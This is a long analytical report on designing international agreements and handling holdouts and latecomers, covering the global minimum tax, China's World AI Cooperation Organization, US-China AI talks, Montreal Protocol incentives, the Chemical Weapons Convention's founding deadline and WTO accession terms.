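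The undertaxed profits rule penalizes firms from countries that stay outside the agreement. If a government refuses to tax its companies up to the minimum, other governments collect the difference, so the companies save no money. This reduces the benefit of staying out without requiring anyone to restrict trade. The rule could even apply to profits that an American company earned in the United States, if tax credits had brought its rate there below 15 percent.

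President Trump declared in January 2025 that the agreement had no force in the United States. In May the House of Representatives passed a bill with a retaliatory provision, Section 899. It would have raised taxes by five percentage points a year, up to 20 points, on companies and investors from countries that applied the undertaxed profits rule. In June the other G7 members accepted that American companies should be exempt, and Congress dropped the provision.

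The wider group of more than 140 countries and jurisdictions adopted the arrangement in January 2026. American multinationals no longer face the undertaxed profits rule or top-up taxes that other countries charge on a parent company. The members gave up the rules that applied to these multinationals' profits in other countries, but kept the top-up taxes they could enforce at home, on profits earned within their own borders.

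The exemption is formally open to any country whose tax system meets certain standards, but in January 2026 only the United States qualified. The American rules are not fully equivalent, because they let a company average high taxes in one country against low taxes in another. The participating governments plan to review the arrangement by 2029.

In the ten-state example, exempting the large outsider does little harm to the other nine, since each still gets 5 and has no reason to leave. But others may ask for the same exemption, because a member that could leave with one would get 8 instead of 5. Whether the minimum tax survives may depend on how the governments treat the next large country that asks for an exemption.

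The tax agreement fared better than the shipping framework partly because dozens of countries had already written it into law, so they could offer to drop some taxes and keep the rest. The shipping framework's supporters had only a draft. Two cases cannot prove a rule, but they suggest that members are in a stronger position if they write their own obligations into law before confronting a large outsider.

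### The World AI Cooperation Organization

A rival club, like retaliation, makes staying out of the original agreement more attractive. A club has to continue providing benefits to keep its members, whereas a threat of retaliation requires few resources if it is never carried out. A club also causes less resentment than retaliation.

China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The signatories included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, 10 African countries and 12 Asian countries (Stan, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, 2026). Eight more countries signed at the end of July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign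 Representatives* (Fudan University, 2026): Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam.

By November WAICO had 38 founding members. China's legislature approved the agreement on 6 November, making China the first country to ratify it (Cao and Sun, 2026, *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The Chinese foreign ministry said the organisation was still being set up and invited more countries to join.

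The terms are easy to accept. According to Sytnik's *Интеллектуальное большинство* (2026), any state can join, and each member has one vote in the council, which decides by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus. The organisation deals only with civilian uses of AI. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) lists its functions, which include harmonising technical standards, making systems work together and supporting open-source software. None of these functions requires a member to limit what its companies build.

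Xi Jinping also promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). That is few for so many countries. Xi offered the places to developing countries in general, so they give no country a reason to join unless China reserves them for members. The prospect of better access to Chinese technology may matter more, but that also depends on China. Sytnik points out that a minority of countries control the models, computing power and data, so equal votes in the council may not give the other members much influence.

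In *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) compared the plan for the organisation with 14 other AI instruments and institutions, shortly before the agreement was signed. They found that only WAICO and an earlier Chinese initiative combined membership open to all states with a focus on development and national sovereignty. Western-led bodies mostly chose members by shared values and concentrated on safety and rights. But WAICO scored one out of five for its institutional machinery, because it had no charter, budget or voting rules yet. The signed agreement has since filled some of these gaps.

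American-led groups choose partners that the United States trusts. One is Pax Silica, a non-binding initiative on AI supply chains that had 24 members by June 2026, according to *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence* (Tao, 2026). Kazakhstan is listed as a member of both Pax Silica and China's AI alliance. Countries can belong to two groups as long as neither objects, but in August the American government was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not, according to *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Such an ultimatum can backfire, because countries that have to choose will compare everything each side offers, and some may decide that a group without obligations is safer.

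WAICO collected 38 signatures in less than a month, while the Council of Europe's AI convention had 21 after two years. Light obligations attract signatures, so the difference does not mean that WAICO will do more to govern AI. But a government that joins WAICO can refuse a stricter agreement and still point to its membership of an international AI body.

### What the United States and China agreed on AI

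The United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced AI industries, have also been talking directly. At a summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The White House said that they had also agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

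Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans always to be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither government has explained how this would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). It is therefore unclear which decisions the understanding covers, what counts as human involvement or how either side could check that the other is complying. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower commitment that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both sides included it in their published accounts.

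Trump publicly rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that new American restrictions on AI chips also strained relations.

The talks could still give the two governments a channel for clearing up an accident or a false alarm, and officials who deal with each other regularly may find it easier to negotiate an agreement later. But for now, there is no agreement that a third country could join and no obligation that either side could accuse the other of breaking.

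### Options for the designer

The most direct solution is to make the large country a founder. It can then shape the rules, and its market attracts others. In Farrokhi and Lashkaripour's simulations, a climate club could require much more of other countries once China was among its founders. The founder usually receives a concession in return, such as the special status that the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives five nuclear-armed states. But taking part in the negotiations doesn't guarantee lasting support. The United States helped design the minimum tax in 2021, and a new administration rejected it in 2025. A designer should therefore seek ratification, or laws that are hard to repeal, before granting a founder any permanent concession.

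Members can instead recognise the large country's own rules as equivalent. This suits governments that object to foreign control more than to the substance of the rules. The Montreal Protocol similarly exempted non-parties that met its limits, which could be checked by measuring how much of a chemical a country used. The minimum tax accepts a different method of calculation, which makes it harder to tell whether the results are comparable. For AI, two countries could keep separate licensing systems if each could confirm that the other's developers had passed tests of similar difficulty. The members should publish the test for equivalence in advance and apply it to everyone, or recognising equivalence will amount to granting an exemption.

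Narrowing the scope can keep a reluctant country involved, and the American and Chinese safety channel shows that even rivals can agree on something small. But members may weaken the agreement and still not get the country they wanted, as has happened so far in the shipping talks. Making each concession conditional on the holdout's written consent would be safer.

Proceeding without the large country makes sense when members benefit from their own restraint or control something that country needs. The European Union charges ships for emissions on voyages to and from its ports. This has given shipowners a reason to want global rules, and their main association, the International Chamber of Shipping, has asked for a worldwide measure to replace regional charges. Shepherd (2014) suggested in *Accommodating the 800-Pound Gorilla* using trade restrictions on non-parties to broaden American participation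 in the climate agreement planned for 2015. The Paris Agreement did not include such restrictions, so nobody has tested the idea.

This option is most dangerous for military technology, because an outsider can exploit the members' restraint. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines took effect without the United States, Russia or China, and most other countries joined. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members near Russia (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland) decided the ban had become too risky for them, and they withdrew between December 2025 and February 2026. An agreement that limited powerful AI systems would face the same pressure if the United States or China stayed out, so making both founders seems worth a long delay, at least for strict limits.

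### Joining because the status quo has gone

Powerful states can also start an agreement and leave others little choice but to follow. Lloyd Gruber, a political scientist, argued in *Ruling the World* (2000) that states sometimes join an institution even though they preferred the situation before it existed, because once a few states go ahead on their own, the others can no longer keep that situation. He gives the example of Mexico, which sought a free trade agreement with the United States after Canada had concluded one in 1988. In his account, Mexico's leaders would rather have kept the earlier arrangements but feared losing trade and investment to Canada.

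Suppose a state's payoff is 5 before an agreement exists. Once other states have formed the agreement, its payoff is 2 if it stays out and 3 if it joins. It joins voluntarily but is still 2 worse off than before the agreement. Comparing joining with staying out misses this loss because both payoffs are measured after the agreement has formed.

The minimum tax put Ireland in a similar position. Ireland had long attracted companies with a 12.5 percent tax rate, and in July 2021 it declined to support the plan. But if other countries collected the difference up to 15 percent, the low rate would no longer attract investment, and Ireland would be giving up revenue to them. It joined that October, after negotiators agreed to change "at least 15 percent" to "15 percent".

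Gruber's argument implies that a long list of members does not prove that an agreement benefits all of them. This weakens an agreement's claim to legitimacy but does not settle whether it is legitimate. A country that can no longer sell CFCs or shelter other countries' taxable profits has less reason to complain than one that loses access to ordinary technology, because those activities harmed others. It also matters whether the country could influence the rules before they became unavoidable, as Ireland did to a small extent.

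Such complaints matter for a practical reason: states that joined because they had no good alternative are likely to welcome one when it appears. A rival club with open membership and few obligations would be well placed to recruit them.

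## Rewarding the first members

Unlike the loss of earlier options, a reward gives the first members a positive reason to join and stay, but it can also take something from those that join later. The five main kinds, roughly in increasing order of how much they take from later members, are money and technical help, longer deadlines, a say in the detailed rules, reserved seats and posts, and quotas based on past activity.

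### What later members lose

Donors pay for grants and technical help. A newcomer loses nothing when an earlier member receives a grant, and it may be able to apply for one itself. Longer deadlines do some harm to other countries until they expire, because the problem continues in the meantime and companies that comply sooner may lose business to those that comply later.

Giving the first members a say in the detailed rules can have lasting effects. For example, the early parties to the Montreal Protocol drew up the list of CFC products that members could not import from non-members, and countries that joined later inherited it. How much this disadvantages a latecomer depends on how closely its industries resemble those of the early members. A latecomer may even benefit from inheriting a sensible rule, since it doesn't have to negotiate one.

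Council seats are a scarcer reward. If founders permanently hold five of the 15 seats, all later members have to compete for the other ten, however many join.

Quotas based on past activity usually hurt latecomers the most. Suppose members limit their total output to 100 units and give 90 to five founders that have always produced most of it. Ten later members must then share the remaining 10, and none can get more unless another member accepts less. Seabed mining rules created a similar problem by giving priority in claiming sites to "pioneer investors", which had already explored the ocean floor.

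### Time and money under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 offered developing countries extra time but no definite amount of money. *The Future of the Montreal Protocol* (Duval 1999) explains that a developing country qualified if it consumed no more than 0.3 kilograms of the controlled chemicals per person when the agreement took effect. It could then delay each required cut by ten years and meanwhile increase its consumption up to the same limit.

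The Montreal Protocol's grace period for developing countries ended on a fixed date. They had to freeze their CFC consumption from July 1999, whenever they had joined. A country that joined in 1989 could buy CFCs from other parties for ten years before its first limit applied, while one that joined in 1997 could do so for only two. This rewarded countries for joining early without taking anything from those that joined later.

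The limit of 0.3 kilograms per person was generous. China and India had about two billion people in 1990, so together they could have consumed 600,000 tons a year without exceeding it. By comparison, Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund (2003), in *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol*, put world production of the two main CFCs in 1974 at about 813,000 tons. Industrial countries could not protect the ozone layer for long if China and India stayed outside the agreement and their consumption grew.

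Many developing countries were unhappy with the terms of the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Malaysia called them inequitable, and India and China had strong reservations. The protocol mentioned financial and technical assistance only in general language and created no body to provide it. Poor countries would eventually have to give up cheap chemicals to solve a problem that rich countries had mostly caused.

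At a meeting in London in June 1990, the parties agreed to create the Multilateral Fund. Industrial countries pay into it according to the United Nations scale of assessment, which depends mainly on national income, and the money must come on top of their other aid. The Fund covers the "agreed incremental costs" of complying. If a refrigerator factory would cost $10 million with CFCs and $12 million with a substitute, the incremental cost is $2 million.

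Seven industrial and seven developing countries sit on the committee that runs the Fund. Duval cites research describing the Fund as the first international financial institution in which aid recipients could veto decisions. The seats belong to the two groups rather than to founding members, so a developing country that joins late can still serve.

The Fund's first three-year budget was $160 million, with up to $80 million more if further countries joined, chiefly China and India. The budget rose to $500 million for 1994 to 1996 and $540 million for 1997 to 1999. Because donors offered the extra $80 million in advance, China and India, the two largest holdouts, knew that the Fund would grow if they joined. The donors did not have to provide the extra money if the two countries stayed out.

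China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992. Both could have had the grace period from the start, so extra time alone was evidently not enough to attract them. The money probably helped, although trade restrictions on non-parties were also tightening in those years.

For other developing countries, the Fund's effect is less clear. Mexico was the first country to ratify, in March 1988. Malaysia joined in August 1989 and Brazil in March 1990, before the Fund existed but after the parties had begun to discuss one. Most countries joined after the London meeting, but new states and new trade bans account for part of the growth in membership.

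Developing countries might have obtained even more. In *Who will win the ozone game?*, Heister (1993) used game theory to analyse the protocol and argued that these countries did not fully exploit their relatively strong bargaining position over payments.

### How a grace period can weaken an agreement

Heister also argued that the ten-year grace period made the Montreal Protocol less stable. This could happen, for example, if membership saves a country 2 a year in lost trade but complying with the controls costs it 3 a year. Without a grace period, the country would lose 1 a year by joining, so it stays out. With the grace period, it gains 2 a year for ten years and then loses 1 a year, so its best plan is to join now and leave when the ten years are over.

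The problem gets worse if the country's industry grows during the grace period. If compliance would cost 5 a year by then, the country would lose 3 a year by staying in the agreement, and persuading it to stay would take a payment three times as large. A longer deadline therefore works best when something else is likely to change before it expires, such as the price of substitutes or the amount of aid.

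China's plans in the 1990s show why this was a reasonable concern. In 1996 Chinese planners aimed for a 30 percent increase in refrigerators that used CFCs. The government estimated that removing CFCs from refrigerator production would cost $260 million and said it could not meet its commitments without more money and technology.

India had already threatened to withdraw unless the industrial countries paid what they had promised. Donors had pledged $393 million for 1991 to 1994, but by October 1994 the Fund had received only $216 million and paid out $25 million. The United States argued that contributions were not a legal obligation, though Duval thinks there is a very strong case that they were. Payments later improved, reaching about 88 percent of the amount due for 1991 to 1995.

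No party, including China and India, has withdrawn. Developing countries had ended nearly all their use of CFCs by 2010. The instability that Heister described did not break up the agreement, perhaps because the payments continued, substitutes became cheaper, and leaving would have exposed a country to the trade bans.

Extra time can also make a treaty less efficient, even if no country leaves. Sheeran (2006), in *Side Payments or Exemptions*, makes this point about exempting developing countries from climate obligations. If the cheapest reductions are in the exempt countries, the rest of the world has to make more expensive ones or accept smaller total reductions. Payments avoid this, because donors can pay for reductions wherever they cost least. A designer who cannot raise enough money could still offer extra time but forbid new factories during the grace period, so that the eventual cost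 of complying does not grow.

### The founding deadline of the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention offered its first members influence rather than money. The 65th ratification, in October 1996, started a 180-day countdown to the convention's entry into force on 29 April 1997. Under Article VIII, every party belongs to the organisation that carries out the inspections. Only citizens of parties can work as inspectors, and only parties can sit on the 41-member Executive Council that supervises the organisation. A state that had not ratified in time would therefore miss the first council election and the first round of hiring.

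These losses would have been temporary. Council members normally serve for two years, and 20 of the first 41 served for only one, so a state that joined late could soon stand for election. It would still have missed the months in which the new organisation appointed its senior staff and settled how inspections would work in practice. Taking part in those decisions had some value for the United States because it had a large chemical industry.

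The Clinton administration submitted the Chemical Weapons Convention to the Senate in November 1993, but by September 1996 it expected to lose the vote and asked for a postponement. The 65th country ratified the convention the following month. *U.S. Senate Ratification of the CWC* (Parachini, 1997) reports that officials approved a campaign in December to win over senators. The Senate approved the convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the required two-thirds.

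The administration used the founding posts in its campaign for ratification. Six days before the vote, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright warned that the United States would have no inspectors and no seat on the governing board if it missed the ratification deadline, and she repeated the chemical industry's estimate of lost sales (Disarmament Diplomacy, *US Ratifies CWC*, 1997). Opponents disputed the urgency, and Spring (1997), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, called the deadline artificial because the United States could ratify at any time afterwards.

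The deadline probably influenced when the Senate voted more than how senators voted. In *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997), Krepon concludes that nothing but the deadline would have made the White House concentrate on the convention. But Parachini also credits other changes since September, namely the end of the presidential election campaign, a new foreign policy team, and active support from military leaders and the chemical industry. Because so much changed in a few months, nobody can say how many votes the deadline won.

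Trent Lott, the Republican leader in the Senate, announced his support for the Chemical Weapons Convention only on the night of the vote, after President Clinton had promised in writing to be prepared to withdraw if other countries misused the convention in ways that endangered American security. Lott also said that the credibility of two presidents was at stake. Neither reason had much to do with founding posts. Republican senators split 29 to 26 in favour, so his position may have mattered a great deal.

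Other countries' behaviour also suggests that the deadline had some effect. Twelve more states, including China and South Korea, ratified in the four days between the American ratification and the convention's entry into force, bringing the number of original parties to 87 (Leklem, *Senate Gives Advice and Consent; U.S. Becomes Original CWC Party*). Some of the twelve may simply have been waiting for the United States. Russia, which had the largest declared stockpile of chemical weapons, missed the deadline, citing the expense, and ratified in November. A chance to help run a new organisation could hardly outweigh the cost of destroying about 40,000 tons of chemical weapons.

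The deadline also gave the convention's opponents bargaining power. Krepon and colleagues call it a "double-edged sword" because the administration grew more willing to make concessions as the date approached. Senator Jesse Helms, whose committee controlled the convention's progress, secured a reorganisation of the government's foreign affairs agencies. The Senate attached 28 conditions to its approval. One barred inspectors from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad, and Krepon feared that China, Russia and Iran would demand the same.

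This pressure would not have existed if the convention had needed American ratification to take effect. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) Ratification* (1997) reproduces a letter in which Senator Joseph Biden told his colleagues that the convention would start "with or without the United States". The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty names the United States among the states that must ratify it before it can take effect, so the Senate faced no such deadline when it rejected that treaty in 1999. The two treaties differed in other ways too, but a founding deadline can put pressure on a large state only if the others can start without it.

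### Production before the Montreal baseline

A quota based on past activity can change what countries do before an agreement exists. The Montreal Protocol measured industrial countries' cuts from their 1986 levels, so a country that had produced more in 1986 could produce more afterwards.

Suppose a producer expects to have to halve its output for ten years. Each extra ton it makes in the base year will let it make half a ton more in each of those ten years. If the right to produce a ton is worth $100 each year, the extra ton brings in $500 of future rights, so the producer gains as long as it loses less than $500 making it. More generally, inflating the baseline pays when (1 − c)nv exceeds k, where c is the required cut as a fraction, n the number of years the quota lasts, v the yearly value of the right to produce one ton, and k the loss on each extra ton in the base year.

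Auffhammer and colleagues looked for signs of this behaviour before 1987. World production of the two main CFCs fell by an average of 3.54 percent a year from 1974 until the end of 1982, then grew by an average of 6.15 percent a year from 1983 to 1987, while governments were negotiating controls.

The study treats the world as two players, the United States and everyone else, each choosing its yearly production in response to the other's. Separate figures for other countries did not exist, so the second player consists mainly of producers in Western Europe and Japan. Using data from 1958 to 1987, the study estimates how much each player increased its production when the other produced one more ton, after adjusting for national income and the price of oil.

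| Period | Circumstances | American response to an extra ton elsewhere | Response elsewhere to an extra American ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–1974 | Governments do not know that CFCs harm the ozone layer | 0.84 tons | 1.06 tons |
| 1975–1982 | Scientists have given a warning, and the United States bans non-essential aerosols | 0.61 tons | 1.69 tons |
| 1983–1987 | Governments negotiate over binding limits | 0.58 tons | 1.78 tons |

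American producers became slightly more restrained in the last period, perhaps because they had already invested in substitutes, while producers elsewhere responded more strongly than before. Auffhammer and colleagues conclude that the producers outside America were probably anticipating the agreement. They estimate that the changes in behaviour added about 200,000 tons of CFCs in the years before the protocol, or roughly 1 percent of all the CFCs the world had ever produced.

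The timing makes this conclusion less secure. Most of the change outside the United States had already happened by 1975–1982, before anyone was negotiating over limits. The study attributes that earlier change to the American aerosol ban, which let foreign companies take over part of the market. Between 1975–1982 and 1983–1987, the response rose only from 1.69 to 1.78 tons, or about 5 percent. The estimate of 200,000 tons compares 1983–1987 with 1958–1974, so it includes the earlier change.

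Other explanations also fit the data. Thirty yearly observations are few for a model with this many variables, and the researchers could not rule out that they had specified it wrongly. They also could not observe individual factories, so they could not tell whether companies made more CFCs or only reported more. Producers in 1983 could not have known that negotiators would choose 1986 as the base year. Economic recovery after the recession of the early 1980s may explain some of the growth, although the researchers tried to adjust for income. The study makes baseline inflation plausible in this case, but the incentive to inflate is easier to establish than its effect.

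### Choosing a baseline

Baseline inflation increases the harmful activity in the short run and, if every member's quota is a percentage of its own baseline, raises the total that the agreement permits. It also penalises restraint. The United States had banned non-essential aerosols in 1978, so its 1986 baseline was probably lower than it would otherwise have been. This is another case of the hold-up problem, in which early effort earns a country worse terms.

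Quotas based on existing stocks, such as weapons or computer chips, create a stronger temptation to build up before the baseline date. A company that makes extra CFCs has to sell them or pay to store them, whereas a government that buys extra chips can use them for years. It loses little by buying early, and the agreement would then let it keep the larger stock. If the stock itself is dangerous, the risk could be highest in the months before the baseline date.

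The simplest protection is to set the baseline at a date before governments expected an agreement. The Non-Proliferation Treaty used a similar cut-off of January 1967. But a past date requires reliable records, which may not exist for a new technology. It also favours countries that started early, and can give them a permanent entitlement based on a temporary lead.

Averaging over several years makes inflating a baseline more expensive. With a three-year average, a producer has to make an extra ton in each of the three years to gain as much as one extra ton would bring under a single-year baseline. The Montreal Protocol used such an average for developing countries, but the years, 1995 to 1997, were set in 1987, which gave those countries eight years' notice. The protocol limited the damage by capping the baseline at 0.3 kilograms per person. A designer could similarly cap each quota by population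 or by some measure of need.

Shrinking quotas on a fixed schedule also reduces the reward for inflating them. In the formula, a deeper cut raises c and an earlier end lowers n. In 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs completely by 2000 instead of only halving production, as originally planned, which made an inflated 1986 baseline worth much less. If members intend to keep using the technology, the quotas cannot fall to zero, but the agreement can still move them gradually from past use to a rule that treats old and new members alike.

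The ratings below are judgements based on a few cases. They assume that the agreement makes membership worthwhile in the long run, as it does in the ten-state example once the tipping point has passed.

| Reward | Pull on the first members | Cost | Risk of lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money and technical help | Strong for poorer states that face high costs, weak for rich ones | High for donors | Low if payments cover actual costs and later members can also apply |
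| Longer deadlines | Moderate, and stronger when combined with access to trade | The harm continues and may grow in the meantime | Low if the end date is fixed, moderate if members can negotiate extensions |
| A say in the detailed rules | Moderate for states with large industries in the field | Little money, but the rules may suit the founders best | Moderate, because rules are hard to change once companies have adapted to them |
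| Reserved seats and posts | Weak to moderate if temporary, strong if permanent | Little money, but fewer places for others | Low with short terms and open elections, high with permanent seats |
| Quotas based on past activity | Strong for states that already do the most, weak for the rest | A possible rush before the baseline date and smaller shares for latecomers | High unless the quotas shrink or move to a common formula |

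## Setting entry terms for latecomers: the WTO

An agreement can also discourage waiting by setting stricter terms for states that join later. Many countries entered GATT, the main world trade agreement from 1948 to 1994, with almost no concessions. Since the WTO replaced it in 1995, applicants have negotiated for about ten years on average and rewritten much of their trade law. A few governments may have hurried to join before the terms became stricter. For most latecomers, though, the terms seem to have depended more on the value of their markets and their relations with existing members than on when they applied.

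### Three ways in

The 23 founders of GATT each offered tariff cuts in return for cuts by the others, but some offered little. Davis and Wilf point out in *Joining the Club* (2017) that India and Brazil, members from 1948, stayed highly protectionist.

Former colonies of members had an easier route to membership. When a colony became independent, the country that had ruled it could sponsor it by certifying that the new state controlled its own trade policy. The new state then became a member without negotiations or a vote. Davis and Wilf count 78 countries that qualified for this route and 64 that used it.

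Everyone else had to negotiate, but GATT members could choose to be lenient. South Korea was assured that it would not have to open its markets much, and it joined in 1967 after only three meetings. Poland joined the same year and kept its planned economy. Tariffs have little effect where the state decides what to import, so Poland instead promised to buy more from members each year.

The sponsorship route closed when the WTO began work in January 1995. GATT's members could become original WTO members, but every other government has to apply under Article XII of the WTO's founding agreement. Article XII allows a state or separate customs territory to join "on terms to be agreed", and sets no minimum or maximum for the commitments an applicant must make. The WTO lists 38 members that have joined this way, which brings the total to 166 with the 128 original members.

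### The Article XII procedure

According to *WTO Accessions*, a guide by the US government's trade office, an applicant first writes to the WTO, and the General Council, on which all members sit, then decides whether to set up a working party to negotiate with it. The council decides by consensus, so a single objection can stop an application at the start. Iran applied in 1996, but the United States blocked a working party until 2005, when it and European governments wanted an incentive to offer Iran in talks about its nuclear programme.

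The applicant then submits a description of its trade rules, and members question it in writing and at meetings. Any member can join the working party, and Russia's had about 50 members. According to the WTO (2022), the first 36 governments to complete the process answered an average of 1,019 questions and submitted 188 laws and regulations, some still in draft.

Meanwhile, each interested member negotiates separately with the applicant over tariffs and access for service companies. The applicant must extend the resulting concessions to all members, so a government that asks for nothing still benefits from what the others obtain. Members have no deadline for finishing these talks. At the end of 2021, Bosnia and Herzegovina had signed agreements with 16 members, and the working party was not going to meet again until it finished negotiations with one more. Ethiopia had signed 11 of 17 agreements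 by November 2026, according to the WTO (2026).

The working party combines these agreements with a report and a draft protocol, which contain the applicant's promises on trade rules. It adopts the package by consensus and sends it to the General Council or a conference of ministers. The WTO's founding agreement lets members approve an accession by a two-thirds majority, but in practice they wait for consensus. The applicant then ratifies the package and becomes a member 30 days later.

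One small member can therefore delay a large applicant. Georgia joined the WTO in 2000 and fought a war with Russia in 2008. It withheld its consent to Russian membership until November 2011, when Russia agreed to let a private company monitor goods crossing into Abkhazia and South Ossetia, two regions that had broken away from Georgia with Russian support. Russia joined the following year, 19 years after its working party was set up.

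Waiting also gives an applicant more governments to satisfy, as it does under the Council of Europe's AI convention. Uzbekistan applied in December 1994 but did not pursue its application for 15 years before resuming talks in 2020. Kun.uz's *Uzbekistan aims to join WTO within a year* (2025) reports that the country hoped to join at a ministerial conference in March 2026, and that 16 members had firmly backed it at a meeting a year earlier. UzA's *Uzbekistan reaches final stage of WTO accession negotiations* reports that only talks with Taiwan remained at the start of 2026. The Council of the EU (2026) prepared a decision to support admission at the conference.

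Uzbekistan had not joined the WTO by the end of the conference. In October it concluded talks with its neighbour Kazakhstan, as the Russian news agency Prime reported in *Узбекистан и Казахстан завершили переговоры о вступлении в ВТО* (2026). Kazakhstan became a member only in 2015, so it would have had no say if Uzbekistan had joined before then. In November Uzbekistan still had to conclude a few agreements with individual members, complete some legislation and settle the limits on its farm support, according to the WTO (2026).

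### How long accession takes

The table groups completed accessions by date and shows the time from the creation of the working party to membership. The times for the first 36 are the WTO's figures, and those for the two latest are calculated from their dates.

| Years of joining | Number of members | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 12 | 5.6 years |
| 2001–2008 | 12 | 11.0 years |
| 2008–2016 | 12 | 13.8 years |
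| 2024 (Comoros and Timor-Leste) | 2 | 12.3 years |

The 38 applicants that have joined took an average of about ten years and three months. The increase in waiting times exaggerates how much harder the process has become, because the best-prepared applicants finished first. Few of the earliest to join could have waited long, since most had applied only in the 1990s.

About 22 governments are still waiting to join the WTO. At the end of 2021, pending applications had been open for an average of almost 19 years. Applicants were responsible for some of that delay. Libya applied in 2004 and had not submitted any of the documents needed to begin, while Andorra's working party had met once, in 1999. Designers therefore can't treat long delays alone as proof of harsh terms, because some applicants have lost interest.

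### China's special terms

Article XII lets members ask an applicant for commitments beyond those they have accepted themselves, which trade lawyers call "WTO-plus" commitments. Members can also require an applicant to give up protections that the rules guarantee to everyone else. China's 2001 protocol contains both kinds of terms.

China applied in 1986. Talks on moderate reforms were advancing quickly until members suspended them after the Tiananmen Square massacre of 1989. When talks reopened in 1992, members demanded much deeper reforms. China joined in December 2001, after almost 15 years of negotiations. Davis and Wilf estimate that China's trade in 2001 could have been more than twice as large if it had joined in 1989. This estimate is rough because they extrapolated it from another study's estimate of the average gain from membership.

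China agreed to cap its tariffs at about 10 percent on average. Brazil and India, which both joined in 1948, have average caps of about 31 percent and about 50 percent. China also accepted several rules that applied to very few other members or to none.

| Rule | What it did | When it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Textile safeguard | Let members limit the growth of Chinese textile and clothing imports | End of 2008 |
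| Annual review | Had members examine China's compliance every year for eight years, with a final review later | 2011 |
| Product safeguard | Let members restrict a Chinese product that disrupted their markets | December 2013 |
| Anti-dumping method | Let members ignore Chinese prices when deciding whether exports were unfairly cheap | December 2016, but disputed |
| Limits on export taxes | Prohibited export taxes on all but 84 products | No end date |

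The product safeguard made it easier to restrict Chinese goods than goods from other countries. Under the ordinary rules, a government must show that imports are causing or threatening serious injury to its industry, and must generally restrict imports from all countries. For Chinese goods, it had to show only "market disruption" and could restrict imports from China alone. In 2009 the United States used this rule to impose an extra 35 percent duty on Chinese tyres. China challenged the duty at the WTO and lost.

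The anti-dumping rule was more valuable to importing countries. Dumping usually means selling a product abroad for less than its price at home. By this definition, a Chinese company that sold a bicycle for $80 both at home and abroad would not be dumping. But the rule let an importing government that considered Chinese prices artificial compare the export with a $100 bicycle made elsewhere, conclude that the company was dumping by $20, and charge a 25 percent duty.

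The provision that allowed this comparison expired after 15 years, but other wording in the same section remained, and China and its largest customers disagreed about what it still permitted. In 2017 the European Union replaced its special treatment of China with a test that covers any country whose economy the state significantly distorts. The United States continued to treat China as a non-market economy. China brought a case against the European Union but had it suspended in 2019, and the case lapsed a year later. The expiry therefore had less effect on the duties than on the legal argument.

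Most WTO members remain free to tax their exports. When China taxed exports of industrial raw materials and rare earths, other members brought two cases against it. The Appellate Body ruled in 2012 and 2014 that China could not defend the taxes under GATT's general exceptions for health and conservation, because its promise on export taxes did not refer to those exceptions. China therefore has less freedom to tax exports than countries that never had to negotiate the issue, and this restriction has no end date.

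There was a case for giving China some temporary special treatment. Members were opening their markets to a very large exporter whose government still set many prices, and the safeguards gave their industries time to adjust. But this reasoning does not explain the permanent limits on China's export taxes. Special terms can also become precedents. When Vietnam joined in 2007, it accepted a similar anti-dumping rule, set to expire at the end of 2018.

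### Who gets the hardest terms

China was unusually large, but research on other applicants suggests that countries with more valuable markets generally face harder terms. *Why Do Some Countries Get Better WTO Accession Terms Than Others?* (Pelc 2011) compared the concessions of 18 recent entrants product by product, adjusting for each country's existing level of protection and other characteristics. Members demanded greater concessions from countries that could offer more valuable market access.

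In ordinary trade talks, a large market is an advantage because a government can refuse to open it until others offer something in return. An applicant to the WTO lacks this leverage because existing members only extend to it the concessions they have already made to one another, and each member can wait until it is satisfied with the applicant's terms.

In Pelc's analysis, middle-income countries received the strictest terms. Members showed some restraint towards the poorest applicants, while the richest had the most skilful negotiators. According to WTO figures, the nine least developed countries (a United Nations category for the poorest states) that joined by 2016 made an average of 30 commitments on trade rules. The averages for all entrants imply that the other 27 made about 47 each.

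Davis and Wilf looked instead at when countries applied to join, and found that politics mattered more than trade. They followed countries from 1948, or from independence if that came later, until they applied. Their simplest model covered 144 countries, 137 of which had applied by 2014. In each year, a country that scored ten points higher on a 21-point scale of democracy was about 1.7 times as likely to apply as an otherwise similar one. A country with ten more allies among the members was about 1.8 times as likely.

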